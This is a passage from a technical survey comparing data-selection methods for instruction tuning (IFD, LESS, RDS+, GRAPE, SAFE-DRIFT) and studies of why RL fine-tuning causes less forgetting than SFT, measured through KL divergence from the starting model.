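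Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared DEITA with several other selection rules, including one of their own. Theirs relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For each candidate, they find related examples, cluster them and keep the most complex one from each cluster. They then measure how much easier these become for the model when the candidate precedes them in the prompt as a worked example. They add the candidates that help most to the training set, skipping any that closely resemble an example already in it.

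Han and Huang used each rule to pick 10% of two machine-written datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the results. An automatic judge compared each model with one trained on the full dataset. Every model trained on a 10% subset won more comparisons than it lost. For Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, wins exceeded losses by 21.5% of the prompts under their own rule, 19.8% under a difficulty rule and 7.6% under DEITA.

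The best selection rule depended on the benchmark. With the same model and data, the difficulty rule had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judges responses to open-ended instructions. It scored 7.6%, compared with 5.3% for DEITA. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, DEITA scored 40.9% and the difficulty rule 35.5%. Training on the full dataset sometimes beat training on any subset. Llama solved 55.4% of GSM8K's math questions when trained on all of WizardLM, and at most 52.8% when trained on one of the five subsets.

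The comparison has no random 10% subset, so it is unclear whether the rules selected better examples or the models did better because they were trained less. With the same number of passes over the data, a tenth of the examples means a tenth of the updates, and fine-tuning on Alpaca is known to reduce a model's benchmark performance.

There may also be easier ways to measure quality than using a grading model. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four properties that take little or no computing: the length of an example, the ratio of answer length to prompt length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. For each property, they sorted the examples by score, split them into three bins with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. With two models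 and two datasets, this took 48 runs.

The ratio of answer to prompt was the most reliable guide for selecting examples. Models trained on the highest-ratio bin had lower loss on held-out data in every combination of model and dataset. Similarity between prompt and answer looked useful on the Natural Instructions dataset, but on FLAN the middle similarity bin did best, apparently because it contained 49% of FLAN's high-ratio examples. When the researchers removed the high-ratio examples, the middle bin's advantage disappeared. Removing the high-similarity examples hardly changed the results for the ratio.

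The amount of answer text explains part of this finding, as Necula and colleagues themselves argue. The prompt serves mainly as context, so if two bins have the same number of tokens, the one with longer answers gives the model more to learn from. They ran each experiment with only one random seed. The judge's scores for the bins overlapped heavily, so the evidence rests mostly on held-out loss, which was a poor guide to answer quality for both InstructGPT and LIMA.

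### Difficulty

Easy demonstrations produce small gradients, so training on them looks like wasted computing. The simplest difficulty score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which takes one pass of the model over each example. A high value can mean an instructive answer or a garbled one. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the difficulty rule in Han and Huang's comparison, tries to isolate the instruction's contribution:

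IFD(y|x) = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y)

If an answer has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 4 after its instruction, its IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer, and the rule treats such examples as hard and worth keeping.

Hard examples are not necessarily the most useful for teaching a model. Han and Huang ranked each dataset by difficulty, measured by IFD, and again by how much each example helped as a worked example in the prompt. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10.1% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Han and Huang describe the relation as negative in their abstract, but the rank correlations over the full datasets are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26 respectively.

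In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared selecting examples by difficulty with sampling them at random. They measured difficulty with five scores: perplexity, the model's average confidence in the answer over several passes of training, the variability of that confidence, the variance of the gradients, and a comparison between models trained with and without the inputs. All but perplexity require training on the full dataset first, and the last requires it twice, so scoring can take more compute than the smaller training set saves.

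The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday reasoning. Random samples were competitive at every size and often best. By 50%, most methods, including random sampling, nearly matched training on the full datasets, so careful selection can add little beyond that point.

### Coverage

Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples are concentrated in one part of a dataset. To check, they represented each example by the model's internal state at its last token and clustered these representations. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, to compare each subset's spread over the clusters with that of the full dataset. Random subsets always had the lowest average divergence, and lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy, with rank correlations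 between −0.71 and −0.90. However, these correlations pool subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets resemble the full dataset more closely and usually train better models, so size could explain part of the correlation.

The same clusters can be used to select training examples. To pick 500 examples, the researchers sort the pool into 500 clusters and draw one at random from each. The scoring takes a single pass over the data. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this method did about as well as random sampling, which is expected if random sampling already covers a uniform dataset.

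The advantage of coverage should grow when the data are more mixed, so Pandia and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample of the Tülu 3 training data, which spans many domains. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model scored 62.6% when trained on 5% of the data selected by coverage, 61.2% with a random 5%, and 62.2% with the full set. On BBH, the two methods stayed within about a point of each other at every size. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, random sampling did better at 5% of the data (36.5% to 31.8%) and coverage did better at 25% (40.2% to 37.5%), while training on the full set gave 45.9%.

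Bad subsets made a larger difference. A model trained on the 1% of examples with the highest perplexity scored only 11.5% on BBH and 6.5% on HumanEval, compared with 47.4% and 30.8% for a random 1%. Coverage seems to matter more for avoiding very poor results than for improving on a reasonable sample. Choosing the highest-perplexity example within each cluster brought no gain either.

### Why the best difficulty depends on the amount of data

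The multiple-choice experiments drew training and test questions from the same datasets. Difficulty can matter more when developers want a model to solve problems harder than most of its demonstrations. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with math data and measured difficulty by the length of the demonstrated reasoning.

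Liu and colleagues' results conflicted at first. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B learned most from the examples of middling difficulty, scoring 68.3% on a math test after training on that third of the data, against 61.1% for the easiest third and 61.7% for the hardest. On another dataset, the easiest third was best. The amount of data explained much of the conflict. Dropping the longest tenth of the examples improved results for small training sets but worsened them for large ones. Dropping the shortest tenth made little difference for small sets but improved results for large ones.

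They then used artificial word problems in which the number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. They first trained the model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned each of several copies on a single level of difficulty and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Fine-tuning on easy problems improved answers to easy problems but worsened answers to hard ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of very hard problems made the model worse at every level. The training loss had converged in those runs, so the model had fitted the examples without learning a method that worked on new ones.

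More data narrows this second gap, so the best difficulty rises with the size of the training set. It also rises with the ability of the starting model. A fixed rule such as "keep the hardest 10%" will therefore help at some dataset sizes and hurt at others. Harder examples in these experiments are also longer, which complicates the comparison because a harder set contains more text than an easier set with the same number of examples.

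### Gradient influence and LESS

Selecting examples by difficulty or coverage ignores what the developer wants the model to do. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few examples of a desired ability and looks for training data that would lower the model's loss on them.

Suppose training takes one step on a candidate z with learning rate η, which moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z). To a first approximation, the loss on a target example z′ changes by

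ℓ(z′; θ_new) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

For example, a model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target gradient of (1, 2). A candidate with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 4 with the target gradient, so training on it lowers the target loss by about 0.4. A candidate with gradient (2, −1) has a dot product of 0 and leaves the loss unchanged. A candidate with gradient (−1, −2) has a dot product of −5 and raises the loss by about 0.5.

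Xia and colleagues changed this formula in two ways. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using its past gradients, so LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with the step Γ that Adam would take. The second change concerns length. An answer's gradient is an average over its tokens, and it tends to be smaller for long answers, so the plain dot product fills the training set with short ones and the resulting model performs markedly worse. LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the vectors, and adds up the scores over several saved versions of the model:

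Inf(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i cos( ∇ℓ(z′; θ_i), Γ(z; θ_i) )

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model for four passes on a random 5% of the pool, updating only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and save a copy after each pass.
2. With each saved copy, compute the Adam step for every candidate in the pool, compress it to 8,192 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves dot products, and store it.
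3. Compute the target examples' gradients in the same way, average them within each subtask, and give every candidate its best score on any subtask.
4. Train the final model on the top 5% of candidates.

The pool had about 270,000 examples. The target set for TyDiQA, a question-answering test in nine languages, had one example per language. Training on the selected 5% often beat training on the whole pool. Xia and colleagues also report that LESS selected examples with the same kind of reasoning as the target, while other methods often matched only its language or topic.

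The second step uses most of the compute because it runs a forward and a backward pass over the entire pool for each saved copy of the model. Developers can reuse the stored vectors for new targets, and a small model can score examples for a larger one. The method scores each candidate separately, so two near-duplicates can both rank highly even though the second adds little.

### Where a random sample catches up

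LESS combines a way of representing examples with a way of selecting them. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. For each of five target tasks, they trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples selected from a pool based on the data for Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3.

Of the three representations they tried, only LESS's gradient vectors consistently predicted the model's loss on the target examples. When the researchers used these vectors to sort the pool into ten bands by distance from the target and trained on 500 examples from each, loss rose steadily with distance. A lower loss did not guarantee better answers. In the closest band, training on examples chosen with a general-purpose text-embedding model gave a much higher target loss than training on LESS's selection, but better performance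 on four of the five tasks.

The original LESS selection rule, which takes the candidates with the highest scores overall, consistently did worse than the alternatives. A round-robin rule, which cycles through the target examples and picks the nearest remaining candidate for each, worked best for small training sets. This would be expected if the highest scores cluster around a few target examples.

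The advantage over random sampling was clearest at the smallest sizes and generally shrank toward 10,000 examples, where random samples often matched or beat popular selection methods. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on this advantage. Its main term falls as B^(−1/d), where B is the number of selected examples and d is the dimension of the vectors. With 8,192 dimensions, that term shrinks by only about 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples, so the bound doesn't give a practical cut-off, although the data may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions. With Dolci Instruct, another instruction dataset, however, no selection rule showed a consistent trend with size. In some cases, even the best selection failed to improve on the untrained model.

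*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reported that filtering large instruction datasets often brings little advantage over random selection. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found the same for most selection rules, with one notable exception. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million, and trained Llama 2 7B on the selected examples.

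| Selection rule | Average score, pool of 200,000 | Average score, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too costly to run |
| Text-embedding similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ takes a position-weighted average of the model's internal states over each example's tokens, then compares candidates with the target examples by cosine similarity. It needs no gradients. The two difficulty rules did worse than random sampling and fell further behind with the larger pool, presumably because it contains more examples that are extreme and useless for them to select. About two-thirds of RDS+'s lead over balanced random sampling in the large pool came from AlpacaEval and GSM8K. Its lead on MMLU and BBH was under 3 points.

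Ivison and colleagues' results on training set size also appear to contradict Nayak and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. When Ivison and colleagues counted the computing spent on selection, RDS+ overtook random sampling only for training sets of hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, where it gained about two points on average for less total computing. Nayak and colleagues left out the computing spent on selection and compared only the resulting models. Scoring a pool takes the same amount of computing however many examples a developer then keeps, so it adds proportionally more to a short training run than to a long one.

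Selection is therefore worthwhile in two situations. In the first, the developer has a narrow target, trains on a few hundred to a few thousand examples, and has enough compute to score the candidates. In the second, the pool is very large and uneven, and the developer uses a rule that needs little compute, such as RDS+. With 326,000 selected examples, RDS+ beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture of the same size. Selection helps least when the pool is already uniform and the developer can train on half of it.

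### Repeating a small set

These comparisons all vary which examples the model sees. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) instead varied how often it sees each one. They trained base models on demonstrations with long written reasoning and kept the number of updates fixed, so a run could make one pass over 51,200 examples, two over 25,600, and so on. They drew the smaller sets at random.

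Repeating a small set of examples worked much better than training once on a larger set. On two years of a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), Olmo 3 7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and further passes made some models worse.

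| Passes over the data (51,200 updates in all) | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Much of the improvement came from the model learning to end its answers. After one pass, Olmo 3 completed 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit; after 32 passes, it completed about 89%. A demonstration may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning but only one stop token, so a model may need to train on many endings, or on the same endings many times, before it stops reliably.

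Demonstrations can be useful even when their final answers are wrong. In a separate experiment, a larger Qwen model wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers split them by whether the final answer was right. After 16 passes, Olmo 3 scored 40.0% on the 2024 competition when trained on the wrong answers and 37.3% when trained on the right ones. The wrong answers may have come from harder problems, which would make them better examples of extended reasoning. If so, keeping only demonstrations with verified answers could discard some of the most useful ones.

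Held-out loss rose with repetition, a usual sign of overfitting, but repetition caused less forgetting on MMLU than single passes over larger sets with the same number of updates. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model may still have lost facts, as Gekhman and colleagues saw after many passes over unfamiliar ones. The training runs were also short. Olmo 3's recipe makes two passes over more than two million examples, and Kopiczko and colleagues did not test whether repeating a few hundred examples could replace that.

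### SAFE-DRIFT and a budget for drift

MMLU is a proxy here for everything the developer did not mean to change. Most selection rules ignore such side effects. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia et al., 2026) accounts for them when selecting examples. Like LESS, its method takes a few target examples, but it also takes a set of reference prompts on which the model should keep its present behaviour. It concerns drift from the starting model to the supervised model.

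They define drift as the average over the reference prompts of the forward KL, KL(π_start ‖ π_new). It is at its minimum of zero when the weight change Δθ is zero, so its slope there is also zero. For small changes the leading term is therefore quadratic:

D(Δθ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one samples the model's own answers to the reference prompts, takes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, and averages the results. A direction in weight space has a high value in F if moving along it greatly changes the probabilities of those answers. Suppose a model has two weights, and F has the value 25 for the first and 1 for the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 then causes 0.125 nats of drift, while changing the second by the same amount causes 0.005.

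SAFE-DRIFT looks for the weight change that most reduces the target loss while keeping the quadratic cost under a budget ρ and the length of the step under a limit ε. If g is the gradient of the target loss and both limits bind, the best direction is

Δθ* ∝ −(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and the budget determines the number α. If the target pulls equally on both weights and α is 1, the formula divides the first pull by 26 and the second by 2, so the model moves 13 times as far along the cheap direction. A looser budget means a larger α. At 1,000 the divisors are 1,025 and 1,001, and the two moves are almost equal. With an unlimited budget F drops out, the best direction is simply −g, and selection reduces to finding examples whose gradients align with the target's, which is the principle of LESS.

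No single training example produces exactly this change, so the method adds examples one at a time to bring their combined update as close to it as possible. It penalises errors more heavily in the directions where they matter most. As in LESS, computing the gradients takes most of the compute.

If a drift budget limits the average KL on the reference prompts to 0.02 nats, the probability of any given set of undesirable answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points on average. This guarantee applies to the model's actual KL, but SAFE-DRIFT controls only the quadratic estimate of it.

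Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on OLMo 2 7B in four settings. When the model was trained on code, its HumanEval score rose by 13.2 points, close to the 13.6 from a random sample. A measure of stereotyping changed by 0.15 points, compared with 0.54 to 1.16 for the other selection rules, but this result varied by 0.66 points between runs, so the difference is uncertain. The trade-off was clearer on medical questions, where SAFE-DRIFT gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for the other rules. It lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, while the other rules lost 6.2 to 8.3. Training on emotional-support dialogues also improved mathematics, so there was little loss to prevent. In the fourth setting, SAFE-DRIFT had the best average on following instructions, but its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

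The measured KL is less favourable. Jung and colleagues repeated the code experiment with five starting models, selecting 15% of the pool each time.

| Starting model | KL with SAFE-DRIFT | Lowest KL with another rule | KL with the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.0044 | 0.0044 (gradient diversity) | 0.0110 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0036 | 0.0031 (random; gradient diversity) | 0.0091 |
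| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0037 | 0.0030 (gradient diversity) | 0.0076 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.0127 | 0.0098 (LESS) | 0.0209 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.0084 | 0.0087 (LESS) | 0.0122 |

SAFE-DRIFT clearly reduced drift compared with training on the whole pool, but so did training on a random 15% of the pool. Most of the reduction therefore came from training on fewer examples. SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest KL outright with only one of the five models. With OLMo 2 7B, its predicted drift was less than a tenth of any other rule's, yet its measured KL was higher than a random sample's.

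In the medical setting, SAFE-DRIFT's KL was about 4.0. Adding a direct KL penalty on the reference data during fine-tuning lowered KL to 2.0 with LESS and 1.5 with a rule that selects for diverse gradients. In the emotional-support setting, SAFE-DRIFT had the highest KL of the four methods compared, 0.39, but it also improved the reference scores most. A model can evidently change its answers a lot while getting better at the task the developer wanted to protect.

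The gap between predicted and measured drift is unsurprising, since the quadratic formula describes one small step and fine-tuning takes many. Developers who use the method still have to measure KL after training, and Jung and colleagues recommend using that measurement to choose the budget. They also warn that the approximation may fail in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from its starting point.

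## Whose answers to imitate and how far the model moves

Suppose a prompt has two equally correct answers, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If every demonstration uses the first answer, a fully trained model always gives that answer, and its reverse KL from the starting model is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. If every demonstration uses the second answer, the reverse KL is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. Both models are always right, but the second has moved about 22 times as far from the starting model, as measured by reverse KL.

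Forward KL, which averages over the starting model's answers, is infinite in both cases because each trained model gives zero probability to one of those answers. If training stops once the demonstrated answer reaches a probability of 0.99, forward KL is about 0.14 nats for the first answer and 3.82 for the second. A developer with several good answers to each prompt can therefore influence how far the model moves by choosing which ones to demonstrate, without changing the task. In this section, drift means the change from the starting model to the trained model, including in experiments that use RL instead of SFT.

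### Keeping the most probable answer

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned this idea into a selection rule called GRAPE. For each prompt, they collect several answers, compute each one's probability under the model they are about to train, and keep the most probable. They then run ordinary SFT on the selected answers. Scoring takes one forward pass per candidate and no gradients, so it needs much less compute than LESS. As written, the rule ranks whole answers by their probability, which shrinks with every added token, so it may also favour short answers.

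Their controlled experiment used about 80,800 prompts on coding, math and logic from the UltraInteract dataset. Six larger models wrote new answers, and the researchers discarded those that reached a wrong result. GRAPE then picked as many answers per prompt as the original dataset had. The table gives average scores on coding and math benchmarks.

| Model being trained | GRAPE | Original answers | Answers from Llama 3.1 405B only | Three times as many answers, drawn at random |
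|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7 | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 |

Training on GRAPE's mixture of answers beat training on those from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model that wrote answers, by 2.7 to 13.8 points. It also beat training on three times as much data by 3.6 to 17.3 points. The comparison doesn't include a randomly selected set of the same size, so part of the gain could come from mixing answers from several models.

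In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 prompts from the public training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, each with at least two existing answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when fine-tuned on GRAPE's choices, 32.8 on a random answer to each prompt, and 34.2 on all 1.03 million answers. It averaged 30.8 on what appears to be the least probable answer to each prompt (the results table labels that row "Highest"). GRAPE's choices beat random answers by between 2 and 4 points for all three models tested, which is a better measure of the rule's value than the larger gaps in the first experiment.

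Following the rule to its limit would mean training a model on its own answers. The researchers tried something close to this by training on answers sampled from an already fine-tuned copy of the same base model. Average scores were lower than with the original UltraInteract answers, falling from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral. The researchers attribute the drop to less variety in the answers. The best demonstrations in these experiments were probable under the model but came from a different source.

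### Whether stronger models make better teachers

When models write the demonstrations, choosing answers largely means choosing the teacher, the model that writes the answers a student model learns from. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that, across many teacher-student pairs, neither the teacher's size nor its own reasoning scores reliably predicted how much the student improved. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student often failed to reach strong results when trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, while a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be too weak for a 14-billion-parameter student.

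*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains such results by how well the teacher does the task and how well the student can model the teacher's answers. On hard GSM8K problems, a 7-billion-parameter teacher was better on both measures than a 3-billion-parameter one. On easy problems, the two were about equally competent, but the student could model the smaller teacher's answers better, and the smaller teacher gave better results. The student could model a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's answers better still, but that teacher made too many mistakes to be useful.

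The best choice of teacher can change with the stage of training. In *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from Mistral, the smaller of two teachers gave better results during pretraining, but after pretraining the students benefited from a more capable one. During SFT, students always did substantially better with a teacher already tuned on human preferences than with a version of that teacher that had only been through SFT. The advantage remained after the students' own preference tuning.

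A student model can also lose old abilities when it is poorly matched to the teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two students trained on demonstrations from Qwen3 32B. Gemma 3 12B got worse at a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3 14B, whose pretraining had made it more like the teacher. The Qwen student also scored higher than the RL-trained models on a set of graduate-level science questions.

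Trying every teacher takes a lot of compute, because each trial requires a new set of answers and a training run. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a score that combines the diversity of a teacher's data with its fit to the student. Students whose teachers were chosen by this score did 7% better on GSM8K and 2% better on MATH, a harder set of math problems, than students taught by the teacher that itself performed best.

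### RL's Razor

A model can improve at a task while losing other abilities, so Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured both in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the math demonstrations and GPT-4o the chemistry ones.

The RL runs on language models used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models per method with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on a set of old ones. RL improved the new task with almost no loss on the old tasks. SFT reached similar accuracy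 only by forgetting, most sharply in math, where even small gains on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. On the chemistry task, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT as the 3-billion-parameter model.

The researchers built a miniature version, called ParityMNIST, to look for the cause. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to answer with a digit of the same parity, so "2" is correct for an image of an 8. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, in which it classified pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and tracked how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1; another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. The RL version rewarded any label of the right parity.

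Forgetting followed a single curve across all these methods when plotted against the forward KL from the starting model, KL(π_start ‖ π_new), measured on the new task. A quadratic fit to the toy results accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

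If KL determines forgetting, suitable demonstrations should let SFT forget as little as RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with "oracle" labels for ParityMNIST. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the starting network assigns probability 0.4 to "4", 0.2 to "8", 0.2 to the other even digits combined, and 0.2 to the odd digits. The oracle removes the odd digits and rescales the remaining probabilities, so half the labels are "4" and a quarter are "8". SFT on these labels forgot less than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. In both cases, the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

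A short identity explains why such labels keep the model close. Let p be the starting distribution, S the set of correct answers, p(S) their total probability, and p_S the starting distribution restricted to S and rescaled. Any policy q that gives only correct answers satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S)

The last term is the unavoidable reverse KL from giving up wrong answers, and the policy with the lowest reverse KL is p_S. Suppose the model in the opening example also gives a wrong answer half the time, so its probabilities are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. Removing the wrong answer while keeping the correct ones at nine to one gives a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Always demonstrating the common correct answer raises it to 0.799 nats, and always demonstrating the rare one raises it to 2.996.

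RL with a correct-or-incorrect reward moves toward p_S because it samples from the current model and reinforces whatever succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of RL reaches the correct policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. However, the best predictor of forgetting they found is forward KL, which the proof does not cover. They also leave open why a change in the model's behavior on the new task should disrupt old ones.

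### Answers from the model itself

RL uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the answers matters by comparing SFT on answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, "self-SFT" on correct answers sampled from the model before training, and RL with GRPO. They trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models on one of three tasks at a time: following checkable instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target from given numbers. They measured forgetting as the average drop across the other two tasks, plus a math benchmark and two safety tests.

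The table gives results for the larger models and includes REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm. Each cell shows the points gained on the target task, then the points lost elsewhere. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
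| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Self-SFT did not prevent forgetting. Training Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU lowered its scores on other tasks by 34.6 points with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Self-SFT uses answers sampled from the initial model, which are on-policy only at the first step because the model changes during training while the dataset stays fixed.

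Chen and colleagues then tried "Iterative-SFT", which samples a new set of answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the prompts. On two Qwen models, this matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT. A developer may get most of the protection against forgetting without sampling new answers at every step, which takes up much of the compute in RL.

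GRPO's KL penalty does not explain the result. The researchers ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and again with 0, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The penalty may matter more over longer runs, which give the policy time to move further.

### One mode and two modes

These findings seem to contradict the usual account of the two KL directions. SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises dropped answers, so one might expect it to preserve old behaviour. RL is closer to minimising reverse KL, which penalises dropped answers far less. To resolve this apparent contradiction, Chen and colleagues simulated learning with one-dimensional bell curves. One curve, or mode, represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old curve.

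The usual account held when the trained policy was a single bell curve. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new mode, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A single curve can cover the new mode only by stretching or by moving away from the old one.

In the next experiment, the policy had two curves, one already near the old mode and another some distance from the new one. Reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the first almost untouched. Forward KL stretched the second curve and also took probability from the first, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. A lower learning rate reduced this forgetting, but the policy then failed to learn the new mode. The two-curve policy probably represents a language model better, since a language model can already do many things before fine-tuning. Reverse KL also began to cause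 forgetting when the new mode was far from both starting curves.

The data matter as well as the direction of KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-mode model and proves that forward KL on new-task data alone is lowest when the old mode has zero weight. If a fraction of the data shows old behaviour, the best policy gives the old mode a weight equal to that fraction. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison gives the two objectives different targets. The forward-KL objective fits only the new data, while the reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that already includes the old behaviour. Part of reverse KL's advantage therefore comes from its target.

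### The dispute over negative examples

Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that models forget less with RL than with SFT, but explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues summarise Lai's explanation as learning from negative examples, since RL makes wrong answers less probable while SFT only trains the model to copy the answers it is given. Chen and colleagues say Lai attributes the reduced forgetting to a side effect of one way of estimating the advantage, the number that weights each answer's update. These descriptions overlap because in GRPO a below-average answer has a negative advantage.

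Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of negative examples from that of on-policy data on the chemistry task, and found that negative examples were neither necessary nor sufficient to reduce forgetting. A version of REINFORCE trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside the model, forgot about as much as SFT.

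In Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimate, also forgot little. In their IFEval results, however, GRPO forgot less than REINFORCE while learning at least as much. GRPO lost 3.4 points with Llama and 0.2 with Qwen, compared with 7.7 and 2.9 for REINFORCE. On-policy data explain most of the difference from SFT, but the form of the update may still matter for some tasks, as Lai and colleagues' explanation suggests.

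### On-policy distillation

SFT and RL also differ in their objective and in how much feedback each answer provides. On-policy distillation lets researchers vary these factors separately. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, usually by minimising reverse KL. Off-policy distillation does the same on answers the teacher wrote.

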